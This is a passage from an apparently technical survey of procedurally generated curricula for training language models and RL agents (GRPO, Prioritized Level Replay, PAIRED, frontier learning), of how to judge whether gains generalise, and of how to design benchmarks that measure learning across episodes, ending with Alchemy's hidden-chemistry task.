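In the usual method, the generator produces a problem and the model writes several answers, for example eight. The verifier gives each answer a reward, often 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. The cycle repeats with new problems.

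GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, gives each answer an "advantage" that determines how strongly to encourage or discourage it. In the version that Faro and colleagues use, the advantage is

A = (r − μ) / d

Here r is the answer's reward, μ is the average reward in the group, and d is the average distance of the rewards from μ. If one of eight answers is correct, the correct one gets an advantage of 4 and each wrong one gets about −0.57. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

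If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8. This is 99 percent at p = 0.5, 57 percent at p = 0.9 and 8 percent at p = 0.99. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on generated sorting and multiplication problems. When they used only the two lowest difficulties, the share of problems with mixed results eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. When they used difficulties from 0 to 100, some problems still gave mixed results, but most were too hard and the model learned inefficiently.

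### Curricula that follow the learner

The simplest remedy is to raise the difficulty once the model does well. Reasoning Gym (Stojanovski et al.) tested this on a task of spelling words backwards, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. One copy of the model started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever its performance exceeded 70 percent over 20 training steps, while another trained on words of all lengths from the start. The copy that started with short words did better on 500 held-out examples, even on the longest words. The experiment covers only one task, and few tasks have such an obvious order of difficulty.

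Zeng and colleagues apply a similar rule separately to each of their 400 generators. Each generator's top difficulty starts at 0 and rises by one whenever the model answers at least 90 percent of problems at that difficulty correctly. Training problems come from a window of the highest difficulties reached so far, so the easiest ones gradually drop out. After 400 steps of training on 256 generators, the top difficulty ranged from 0 to 12 across generators, so no single preset would have suited them all.

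Both rules need a parameter that reliably makes the task harder. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) describes a method that needs only the ability to replay an instance (a "level" in the paper) from its seed. The reinforcement-learning agents learn to predict future rewards as well as to act. After each episode, the method scores the instance by the average size of the agent's prediction errors. Errors tend to be small on instances the agent always solves or always fails, because the outcome is predictable. They are larger on instances the agent solves only sometimes, so the method replays those more often.

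These scores go out of date as the agent changes. The probability of replaying an instance therefore combines two parts:

P = (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C

P_S favours instances with high scores, and P_C favours those the agent hasn't played for a long time. Jiang and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 for Procgen. With 200 training instances per game on the easy setting, their method raised average scores on unseen instances by 28 percent compared with choosing training instances at random. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. Combining their method with one that alters the images the agent sees increased the gain to 76 percent.

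In a separate test on grid mazes, the method moved towards harder mazes during training even though it had no difficulty labels. The choice of training instances can matter more than their number, since an agent that used the method with 6,000 mazes did better on unseen mazes than one that sampled at random from about 4 billion.

Prioritized Level Replay selects from instances that the generator has already made. PAIRED, a method by Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trains a second network to design new ones. If that network earned its reward from the learner's failures, it could simply build mazes with no route to the goal. PAIRED rewards it for regret instead, the gap between the best possible result and the learner's result. Since the best possible result is usually unknown, PAIRED also trains a second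 player, called the antagonist, and estimates regret as

best result of the antagonist − average result of the learner

If success in a maze counts as 1 and failure as 0, and the antagonist succeeds at least once while the learner succeeds in one of four attempts, the regret is 0.75. If the maze has no route, both players score 0, so the designer earns 0 too. The designer therefore gains only from mazes that are possible but still hard for the learner. PAIRED agents did better in unseen mazes designed by people than agents trained on random mazes or against a designer rewarded for their failures.

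The estimate depends on the antagonist, because a solvable maze that neither player solves also gets zero regret. Exact regret is intractable for many complex tasks, as *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains, so these methods have to approximate it.

High regret also doesn't guarantee that the agent has anything left to learn. Suppose two mazes look identical at a fork, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. No agent can reliably choose correctly in both, so regret stays high regardless of training. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that a curriculum that maximises regret can get stuck on instances where regret can't fall further, even though the agent could still improve on others.

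For tasks with only success or failure, another option is to choose instances by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Learnability is highest when p is 50 percent. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it, citing a 2024 finding by Rutherford and colleagues that two common substitutes for regret correlate poorly with learnability.

### Frontier learning

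In September 2026, Faro and colleagues applied these ideas to language models in a method they call frontier learning. If s of a model's n attempts at a problem succeed, the problem's regret is

ρ = 1[s ≥ 1] − s/n

The first term is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. With eight attempts, one success gives a regret of 0.875, four give 0.5, and either zero or eight give 0. The formula subtracts the model's average result from its best, so it resembles PAIRED's estimate with the same model in both roles.

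For eight independent attempts, the expected regret is 1 − (1 − p)^8 − p. The table compares it with learnability.

| Success rate p | Chance of mixed results | Expected regret | Learnability p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 26% | 91% | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 8% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Expected regret peaks at a success rate of about 26 percent, so this curriculum favours problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves.

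A difficulty setting's regret is the average regret on its recent problems. This average contains information that the success rate doesn't. For example, if half of a setting's problems are trivial and the other half are impossible, the success rate is 50 percent but the regret is zero.

The method keeps a buffer of up to 100 settings. At each training step it draws four, favouring those with high regret and those it hasn't used recently. Each has a 30 percent chance of being swapped for a random setting from the generator's full range, which Faro and colleagues call exploration. A setting that isn't swapped may mutate, which means that one parameter changes slightly, for example by adding a die. The chance of mutation is 40 percent if the model's success rate is between 5 and 95 percent, 25 percent if it is higher, and 2 percent if it is lower. New settings join the buffer, replacing those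 with the lowest priority when it is full. The generator then makes 16 problems at each setting drawn or created in that step, and the model attempts each problem eight times.

The method's largest gain was in calculating the exact probability of an outcome from rolling several dice. Faro and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 500 steps and tested it on 16 settings excluded from training. The settings combined two to five dice with 8, 10, 16 or 20 faces, and each had 200 problems. The scores are averages over four training runs with different seeds.

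| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frontier learning | 71.8% |
| Frontier learning without exploration | 62.5% |
| Frontier learning without mutation | 33.5% |
| Best standard alternative | 33.3% |
| New random settings at every step | 23.4% |

The standard alternatives mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 steps, while frontier learning kept improving. It reached 72.6 percent with four dice and 20.7 percent with five, and none of the alternatives exceeded 5.5 percent on either. Its longer runs don't explain the gap. They took 27.8 hours, compared with 18.7 for the fastest alternative, but frontier learning had already reached 68.0 percent after 18.7 hours. The runs took longer partly because the model wrote longer answers to harder problems. Faro and colleagues also tried other learning rates for two of the alternatives, and neither rose above about 35 percent.

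Mutation clearly matters most, since accuracy fell by more than half without it. The contribution of regret is less certain. A version that ignored regret when drawing settings scored 47.1 percent, but it also used the same mutation probability for every setting, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring regret. A setting's priority also rises by 0.05 for every step it goes unused. After 18 steps this bonus is 0.9, more than the highest possible regret, so waiting time may often affect the order more than regret does.

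Gains were smaller in the 200-step experiments. With Qwen models, frontier learning beat the best alternative 50.9 to 44.7 percent on Countdown, 45.2 to 41.1 on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and 34.7 to 31.0 on decimal arithmetic.

### A broader skill or a fitted generator

A model that scores higher after training on a generator may have improved at a skill that other tasks also need, such as keeping track of intermediate results, or it may have adapted to the generator's wording, answer format, usual range of numbers and shortcuts that work on its problems. Test items that differ from the training problems can help separate these explanations.

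| Test items | What they help to rule out | What could still explain a gain |
|---|---|---|
| New instances at the training settings | Recall of stored answers | Adaptation to those settings |
| Unseen difficulty settings | Adaptation to particular settings | Habits that work only on this generator |
| Unseen generators | Adaptation to one generator | Formats and conventions that the collection shares |
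| Outside tests | Adaptation to the collection | Effects that other training would also have had |

The dice experiment used unseen difficulty settings, but this was a fairly weak control because Faro and colleagues excluded only the exact test settings from training. Training could still include settings with the same number of dice and a slightly different number of faces. Excluding every setting with five dice, for example, would have been stricter. All the test problems also came from the training generator, so the 71.8 percent doesn't show whether the model improved at other probability problems.

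Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one category, then tested it on a task from the same category whose generator it had not seen. Accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition. Each test had only 50 problems, run three times, so the smallest gains are weak evidence. The rise from 0 to 3.3 percent in games amounts to about five correct answers out of 150.

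Training on one category also sometimes improved scores in others. After training on algorithmic tasks, the model's algebra score rose from 23.8 to 52.9 percent and its geometry score from 0.8 to 23.2 percent. Training on games raised its algebra score by 21.8 points. But training on algebra or games slightly lowered scores on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles, and training on logic slightly lowered scores on games.

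Some of these gains may come from learning to format answers. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the rapid early rise in training rewards to this. The test scores count only correctness, but a verifier may reject a correct answer that it can't parse. This could explain part of the jump in geometry, where the original model scored almost zero. Comparing the results with those of a model trained only to use the required format would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

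Zeng and colleagues ran a larger test with 50 unseen generators. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 other generators, and accuracy on the unseen ones rose with the number of training generators. A single generator can produce unlimited problems, so this benefit came from variety rather than the amount of data. The result is good evidence that the models learned something more general than the patterns of one generator. However, the same team wrote all 400 generators and chose the 50 at random, so some unseen tasks may closely resemble training tasks.

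### Results on outside tests

Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on Reasoning Gym's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks, then tested them on GSM8K and MATH, two benchmarks written by people who had no part in writing the generators.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH before | MATH after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77.1% | 77.6% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
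| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.2% | 76.7% | 48.5% | 58.2% |

Only Qwen's gain on MATH is clearly larger than chance variation. Since Llama trained on the same kinds of problems and barely improved, the effect depends heavily on the model.

Even a large gain on an outside test may not come from the generated problems in particular. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that gains in mathematics and code barely depended on what a model trained on. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, worked nearly as well as training on mathematics with a verifier. Reasoning Gym compared its trained models with untrained ones, so it can't show whether Qwen would have gained as much on MATH from other material.

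Zeng and colleagues tested the generators as training data on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original dataset. Training on all 400 generators raised the model's average score on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing on the original dataset raised it by 0.49 points with more than three times the computing power. This comparison favours the generators because the model had already learned most of what it could from the original dataset. In a fairer test with another 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on the generators beat training on a large mathematics dataset by about 2 points under the same conditions.

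Reasoning Core's results from August 2026 come from supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce stored answers instead of trying its own. Sileo and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B-Base on ordinary text and instructions, and in some runs replaced a fifth of this material with generated problems while keeping the number of updates the same. The table shows averages over five seeds on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, and on three other reasoning tests.

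| Generated problems | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 |

Reasoning Core's gain on DROP is large, but its other gains are between 0.6 and 1.7 points. Training on Reasoning Gym or SynLogic lowered the score on BBH, so training on generated problems doesn't always help. The comparison also favours Reasoning Core, because Sileo and colleagues designed its short answers for supervised training but kept the other collections' original formats.

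In an earlier, less controlled experiment from March 2026, Sileo and colleagues also added generated problems to the training data of models with fewer than 100 million parameters. The models then assigned higher probabilities to correct answers on outside reasoning tasks. But the added problems also increased the total amount of training, which could explain part of the improvement.

The August paper also includes reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. After 6,000 steps, the model trained on Reasoning Core scored 38.6 percent on BBH, while the one trained on Reasoning Gym scored 23.1 percent. Each condition had only one run, and the model trained on Reasoning Gym scored lower than the original model on a general knowledge test. Sileo and colleagues suspect that the Reasoning Gym run was unstable and treat the gap as illustrative only.

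Researchers trained a 360-million-parameter model separately on each of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks and tested it on other reasoning problems. The tasks that helped most were those on which the model ended with intermediate scores. Tasks it fully mastered helped no more than these, perhaps because the model had learned only a narrow set of possible answers.

More recent work uses larger models and more realistic tasks. In *LegoEnv*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated tasks in simulated business software, such as paying only approved invoices. Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised Qwen3.8-27B from 37.6 to 40.3 percent on AutomationBench, an outside test of office work, and from 73.2 to 77.6 percent on MCP-Mark, a test of tool use. But *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that improvements from GRPO on two sets of programming problems, which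 were not procedurally generated, did not carry over to other programming tests.

### Why success on an adapting curriculum is not progress

An adaptive curriculum changes the difficulty to suit the learner, so the learner's success rate can't measure its progress. Zeng and colleagues' rule makes the problems harder once accuracy at the top difficulty reaches 90 percent, and accuracy then drops. A model may get 80 percent right on lists of five numbers and later 80 percent on lists of fifteen, so its training score is unchanged even though it has improved. Training scores also can't show which of two curricula works better, because each gives the model different problems.

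The highest difficulty reached is more informative, but it can also mislead. Zeng and colleagues' rule never lowers the top difficulty, so the number stays the same even if the model forgets what it learned. Repeated checks also give the model several chances to pass by luck. If each check uses 20 answers, the pass mark is 90 percent, and the model's true accuracy is 80 percent, the model has a 21 percent chance of passing a single check but a 90 percent chance of passing at least one of ten.

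Researchers therefore need a fixed evaluation distribution, meaning the same difficulty settings in the same proportions throughout training. For sorting and multiplication, Zeng and colleagues tested every version of the model on 4,000 problems per task, spread evenly over difficulties 0 to 19, regardless of the difficulty training had reached. Evaluation scores should also leave out any bonuses used in training. Reasoning Gym's training reward, for example, gives 1 point for a correct answer and up to 0.2 points for correct formatting.

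Like any average over difficulty settings, the result still depends on which settings are included. Without the five-dice problems, which make up a quarter of the total, frontier learning would have averaged about 89 percent instead of 71.8 percent. Reporting each setting separately avoids this problem and shows where the model improved.

Developers also have to keep the evaluation items out of their training decisions. If they adjust the curriculum or choose a version of the model based on its score on those items, the score will tend to be too high, even if the model never trains on them. To avoid this, Sileo and colleagues split BBH in two, using one part while developing their generators and keeping the other for the final comparison.

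## Designing a test of learning across episodes

A single score measures what a system can do at one moment, so it doesn't show whether the system learned the task during the test or already knew it. An agent that scores 80 on both its first and tenth attempts at a game has probably learned little from playing. An agent that rises from 20 to 60 over the same attempts seems to have learned a lot, even though its scores are lower throughout.

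Prior knowledge is hard to rule out with language models. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) had agents play *Outer Wilds*, a 2019 space-exploration game in which the solar system resets every 22 minutes and only the player's knowledge carries over. After each episode, the agents answered 164 questions about the game's world and cited the moments in their own play that supported each answer. Over eight episodes, GPT-6.1 Sol's share of correct answers rose from 14.6 to 26.8 percent. But after the last episode, its cited evidence supported only 59 or 68 percent of its correct answers, depending on which model judged them. Since the questions came from a public wiki, the agent may have known some of the unsupported answers from its training data.

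An agent that keeps notes may fail a task on Monday and complete it on Friday with the same weights, so it is a mistake to assume that a system will never do better than it did in its developers' tests. *AgentOdyssey* (2026), which generates text games for such agents, drops machine learning's usual assumption that no learning happens at test time.

### Skill for a given amount of experience

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that high skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. The paper defines intelligence instead as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is roughly how much skill a system gains relative to what it knew and experienced. For a given set of tasks, the formula is

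I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p_C · GD / (P + E)]

θ is the level of skill required, and ω is the value placed on reaching it. The sum covers every course of training C that gets the system to that level, weighted by its probability p_C. P stands for priors, the share of a solution that the system contains at the start. E is experience, the relevant information that is new to the system when it arrives. GD is generalisation difficulty, which is high when behaviour that was good enough in training needs large changes to work in the test.

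Suppose GD is 0.4 for two systems that reach the same skill. One has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.4, and the other has priors of 0.4 and needs experience of 0.1. Both get 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, although the second needed only a quarter as much experience, because the formula charges equally for knowledge from either source. (In practice, GD would usually be lower for the second system, since it takes account of what the system already contains.)

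Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because their definitions use Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet therefore recommends a simpler comparison between systems with similar prior knowledge. The tester sets a skill level that all of them can reach and measures how much experience each needs to get there.

People disagree about whether this efficiency amounts to intelligence, but a test of learning doesn't depend on the answer. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence.

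Chollet's other objection matters more here because it concerns generated tests. He advises against tasks "for which new data can be generated at will", since developers can practise on them without limit. He criticises CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, for this reason and because a new instance of a known game tests only a narrow kind of generalisation. This is a strong objection to a public generator whose rules never change. It is weaker if the rules are new to the developer, either because the tester wrote them after the model's release or because the tester has kept the generator private. The tester can then record all the experience the agent has with those rules.

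### The rule and the instance

A test of learning needs something that stays the same between episodes, usually a hidden rule, or there would be nothing to learn. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 text games with rules that are new or contradict common sense. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. A model that relies on prior knowledge of offices will do badly until it uses the game's feedback.

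The designer then chooses what to change between episodes. Ten of the games repeat the same instance, while the other ten change the characters, objects or layout but keep the rule. In Poisoner, for example, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. Remembering only that the first dish on the list worked doesn't help an agent with the next menu.

| What changes between episodes | What improvement may show | What else could explain it |
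|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent found a good strategy and remembered it | Repeating a list of actions without knowing why they work |
| Layout, names and objects | The agent applies a rule to new cases | A pattern that survives the changes, such as a menu position |
| The rule as well | The agent has become better at exploring | Familiarity with the commands and format |
| The rule, once and without notice | The agent detected the change and learned again | Constant exploration, whether or not anything has changed |

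Li and colleagues also ran the ten changing games with one instance repeated in every episode, to find out how much an agent depends on the details of an instance. If an agent improves much faster when the instance repeats, it was probably relying on details that don't carry over to other instances.

### Memory, feedback and unannounced changes

Memory determines what an agent can carry from one episode to the next. A harness can keep nothing, the full record of earlier episodes, or a summary that the model writes, so any improvement across episodes depends on both the model and the harness. Giving several models the same kind of memory shows which model uses it best. A test can also vary the memory for a single model to find which kind works best for it.

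Feedback affects how much the agent has to work out for itself. If the agent receives only a final score, it must discover which of its actions mattered. If the game scores every action, the agent has much less to work out, and if the game reveals the best action, the agent can copy it.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai et al., 2026) varies the available evidence directly. Its agents choose among four actions in simulated cases from fields such as finance and healthcare, and a hidden rule determines each action's payoff. Before each batch of cases, an agent may invent test cases and see the payoffs of all four actions. After it acts on the real cases, it sees only the payoffs it received, and the harness removes the cases and the agent's choices from memory. Most of what the agent knows about the rule must therefore come from the test cases it invents. When the harness left the completed cases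 in memory, scores rose by an average of 9.4 percentage points. This suggests that the models were better at using evidence than at collecting it, though they also had more evidence.

The rule in *AdaExploreBench* also changes during the run without notice. Another factor replaces one that mattered, and the effect of a third reverses. A low score after the change could mean that the agent failed to notice it or that it had never learned the original rule. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the rule stayed the same, and scores were 6.2 points higher on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 14.7 points, while the weakest models gained less than one point, probably because they had learned too little of the original rule for the change to matter.

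### Measures of improvement

Scores from different games need a common scale before anyone can average them. Wang and colleagues set random play to 0 and the best possible play to 100. Li and colleagues divide each score by a reference score for the game, which is simpler but can give random play a score above 0.

The mean score over all episodes measures overall performance. The best score shows how well the agent did in its best episode, but it tends to rise with the number of episodes even if the agent learns nothing. If an agent's scores vary randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, its expected best score is about 62 after five episodes and 65 after ten.

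Learning gain is the average of the last k scores minus the average of the first k. Li and colleagues set k to the smaller of three and half the number of episodes, rounded down. Learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores. If an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 55 and 60 in five episodes, k is 2, so the gain is 57.5 − 25 = 32.5, and the slope is 10.5 points per episode.

The area under the learning curve also reflects how early an agent improves. For T episodes with scores s₁ to s_T, it is

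area = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ (s_t + s_(t+1)) / 2

*TIDE* (2026) uses the same idea within single attempts, plotting the share of tasks an agent has solved after each turn. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7 percent of the tasks in AlfWorld, a simulated household, but the areas under their curves were 59.0 and 62.9 percent because Gemini solved more tasks early. Yu and Tian count the total places an agent has discovered by the end of each episode. This total can never fall, and even aimless wandering may raise it, so growth alone isn't evidence of learning.

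Regret is the gap between the agent's score and an ideal learner's, summed over the episodes. The ideal learner starts with the same information as the agent and makes the best possible use of everything it observes. If it would score 30, 60, 80, 80 and 80, its total would be 330. The example agent's total is 215, so its regret is 115. A player who knew the rule from the start might score 80 every time, or 400 in total, but it would be unfair to count the extra 70 points against a learner, because they depend on information it didn't yet have. An ideal learner can be calculated only for fairly simple games, as Alchemy does with its "ideal observer".

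The table compares three invented agents, all with a best score of 60.

| Measure | Steady learner | Quick learner | Already skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 20, 30, 50, 55, 60 | 20, 55, 60, 60, 60 | 58, 60, 59, 60, 60 |
| Mean | 43.0 | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| Gain | 32.5 | 22.5 | 1.0 |
| Slope | 10.5 | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Area | 43.8 | 53.8 | 59.5 |
| Regret | 115 | 75 | 33 |

The quick learner has a lower gain and slope than the steady one, although both start and finish at the same scores and the quick learner improves sooner. The starting level includes its second episode, by which time it has already learned most of what it will learn. The quick learner does better than the steady one on mean, area and regret, but the already skilled agent does better still. Subtracting the first score from the area puts the quick learner first, with 33.8 against 23.8 for the steady learner and 1.5 for the skilled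 agent, but the result depends heavily on one noisy episode. The skilled agent also beats the ideal learner by 28 points in the first episode, which suggests that it was lucky or knew something about the game beforehand.

A test can count the episodes or actions an agent needs to reach a set score. The steady learner reaches 50 in its third episode and the quick learner in its second. This measure is closer to Chollet's proposal. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, scores agents on how efficiently they use actions.

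### When later instances are harder

These measures are reliable only if every episode is equally difficult. Suppose the steady learner's instances become five points harder with each episode and nobody notices. Its scores change from 20, 30, 50, 55 and 60 to 20, 25, 40, 40 and 40. The gain falls from 32.5 to 17.5 and the slope from 10.5 to 5.5. The agent appears to stop improving after the third episode, even though it has learned just as much as before.

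Falling difficulty can also make an agent appear to learn when it hasn't. An agent that would always score 40 on equally difficult instances would appear to gain 15 points if each instance were five points easier than the last. In Haunted Inn, a game about assigning guests to safe rooms, one agent's score rose from 100 to 115 after it changed its plan. The guests had changed too, so Li and colleagues cite the new plan as evidence of learning, not the higher score.

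One solution is to equate the instances by using only those that similar agents find equally hard on a first attempt. The other is to counterbalance them, so that every instance appears equally often in every position. With five instances, the tester can use five runs, each starting at a different point in the same cycle. In the example, the average penalty is then 10 points at every position, and the average scores are 10, 20, 40, 45 and 50. The gain is again 32.5 and the slope 10.5.

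Shuffling the instances for each run is easier, but it removes the trend only on average, not in every run. In this example, the order alone would give the slope a standard deviation of 2.5 between runs. Both methods also assume that instances don't affect how much the agent learns, but the agent may learn more from an easy instance if that instance comes first.

### Controls

The most useful control is the same agent with its memory wiped after every episode. Any trend in its scores must come from the instances or from chance. In the example with rising difficulty, a memory-wiped agent might score 20, 15, 10, 5 and 0, a gain of −15. Subtracting this from the learner's apparent gain of 17.5 recovers the true gain of 32.5.

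Li and colleagues included an agent with wiped memory. With Claude Opus 5, its gain on the games with changing instances was −6.3 points, so zero may be the wrong baseline for judging other agents on those games. But two other models with wiped memory had gains close to zero, so the evidence for a trend in difficulty is limited.

Memory can also hurt performance. *TIDE* measures its effect as the area with memory minus the area without it, and for several models the result was negative in FrozenLake, a grid game that they could solve by reasoning without exploring. The two conditions should differ only in memory. Yu and Tian compared agents with and without a knowledge base, but told only the agents with a knowledge base to expect questions about the world, so either the knowledge base or the instruction could explain differences in how the agents explored.

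Repeated runs show how much of a result is luck. Each run has to start without anything the agent learned in earlier runs. Li and colleagues used three runs per game, and the standard deviation of an agent's overall gain was about 2 to 6 points. If two agents each have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the difference between their gains is about 3.3 points, so a difference of 5 could easily be chance. The runs of each game used the same seed, so the standard deviation leaves out variation between seeds. A tester with a generator can easily add more seeds.

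Testing human players shows whether people can learn a game from its feedback. If no one improves, the rule may be impossible to discover. Li and colleagues recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. They compare agents mainly with the top one, three or five players in each game, chosen by their best scores, which is a much higher standard than the average player. Because people remember games they have played, each new run of a game needs a new person.

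### Ceiling effects

An agent that starts at 80 out of 100 can gain at most 20 points, while one that starts at 20 can gain up to 80. Ranking agents by gain therefore tends to favour those that start badly, while ranking them by final score favours those that start well. In *Learn2Play Bench*, the model with the highest mean score did not have the largest gain.

Dividing the gain by the room for improvement partly corrects this. An agent that rises from 80 to 95 has gained 75 percent of what was possible, and one that rises from 20 to 60 has gained 50 percent. But the correction exaggerates small changes near the top, where a rise from 98 to 99 also counts as 50 percent.

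A generator is better because it lets the tester choose a difficulty setting that leaves room to improve. At that setting, a memory-wiped agent should score low, and an agent told the hidden rule should score high. If even the informed agent scores low, the game requires skills other than discovering the rule, such as planning many steps ahead, and a flat learning curve would be hard to interpret.

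### Transfer and forgetting

When a run contains a sequence of different tasks, learning one may help or harm another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the system on every task after it finishes learning each one. R_(i,j) is the score on task j after learning task i, b_j is the score on task j before any learning, and T is the number of tasks. Their two measures of transfer are

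forward transfer = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ (R_(j−1,j) − b_j), for j = 2 to T

backward transfer = [1 / (T − 1)] × Σ (R_(T,j) − R_(j,j)), for j = 1 to T − 1

Forward transfer is how much earlier tasks help with a new one before the system has practised it. Backward transfer is how much later tasks change the score on an old one, measured from the score immediately after learning it. Forgetting is similar but is measured from the best earlier score, as *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) explains. These invented scores show the difference.

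| When tested | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After task 1 | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| After task 2 | 80 | 85 | 25 |
| After task 3 | 65 | 75 | 90 |

Forward transfer is the average of 30 − 10 and 25 − 10, or 17.5. Backward transfer is the average of 65 − 70 and 75 − 85, or −7.5. Average forgetting is larger, at 12.5, because the score on task 1 had risen to 80 before it fell to 65.

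Other papers use the same names for different calculations. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) divides the later score by the earlier one, so a value of 1 means no transfer. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports "negative backward transfer", where a positive number means a loss.

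An agent that remembers the extra tests can learn from them. *PATH-Bench* (2026) avoids this by repeating one test task among others and letting the agent learn only from the other tasks.

Results also depend on the order of the tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an ordinary network on rotated images of handwritten digits. It reached 83 percent accuracy when it saw the training examples in random order, but 53 percent when it learned the 20 tasks one after another. *AgentStream* (2026) therefore tests language-model agents on each domain separately, on all domains in a fixed order, and on a shuffled mixture. Comparing the first two conditions shows whether experience in one domain helps or hurts performance in another.

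Baker and colleagues, who evaluated systems for a US defence research programme on lifelong learning, found that no single measure was enough to judge a system. For example, one version of a system for recognising household objects learned 3.4 times as efficiently as a system trained on one task alone, compared with 1.6 times for a second version. But the first version also forgot much more. Its average score for maintaining performance was −20.8, compared with −0.4 for the second, where zero means no forgetting.

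## Reinforcement-learning agents that adapt to generated worlds

A Procgen agent stops learning when training ends, because its weights no longer change and the standard games offer little benefit from remembering earlier episodes. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to use its memory to keep learning after training ends.

The agent trains on a large set of generated tasks that share some structure. It plays each task for several episodes in a row, and its memory resets only at the end of the run. Rewards from later episodes count too, so it can pay to spend the first episode finding out how the task works. Over many runs, the training algorithm adjusts the weights until they encode a general method for approaching a new task, including what to try first and what to remember. At test time the weights stay fixed, so any improvement during a run is in-context adaptation. (In the Alchemy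 and AdA papers, these episodes are "trials" and a run is an "episode".)

### Alchemy's hidden chemistry

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) tests this kind of learning with a 3D video game. Each episode lasts 60 seconds and starts with three stones and twelve potions on a table. The stones differ in size, colour and shape, and a marker on each shows whether it is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. Dipping a stone in a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The player earns a stone's points by dropping it into a cauldron before time runs out.

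A hidden "chemistry" determines the potions' effects, and it stays the same for the ten episodes of a run and changes for the next run. Each episode has new stones and potions, so an agent can't succeed by repeating the same actions.

All chemistries share a structure. The eight possible appearances of a stone form the corners of a cube. One corner is worth 15 points, three are worth 1, three are worth −1 and one is worth −3. Each potion colour moves stones in one direction along the cube's edges, and the colours come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, so green always reverses red. If a green potion turns a large purple stone into a large blue one, an agent that has learned this structure can infer that a red potion would turn it back and that green will probably affect other purple stones similarly, though some chemistries lack some of the edges.

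The game has 167,424 possible chemistries, which combine 109 patterns of edges, 48 ways to match potion colours with directions and 32 ways to match corners with appearances (109 × 48 × 32). One of the agents trained on a billion runs, so it met each chemistry about 6,000 times on average. It still couldn't rely on stored answers, because nothing in the game reveals which chemistry applies and the agent has to work that out in every run.

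Because the generator's rules are fully known, the team could write reference players. The "ideal observer" keeps track of every chemistry that fits what it has seen, and searches all available actions for the one with the highest expected score at the end of the current episode. It doesn't plan across all ten episodes because that would take too much computation, but one episode usually rules out most chemistries, so its score should be close to the best attainable. An "oracle" knows the chemistry from the start. The "random heuristic" dips a stone in random potions until the stone is worth 15 points, then moves on to another.

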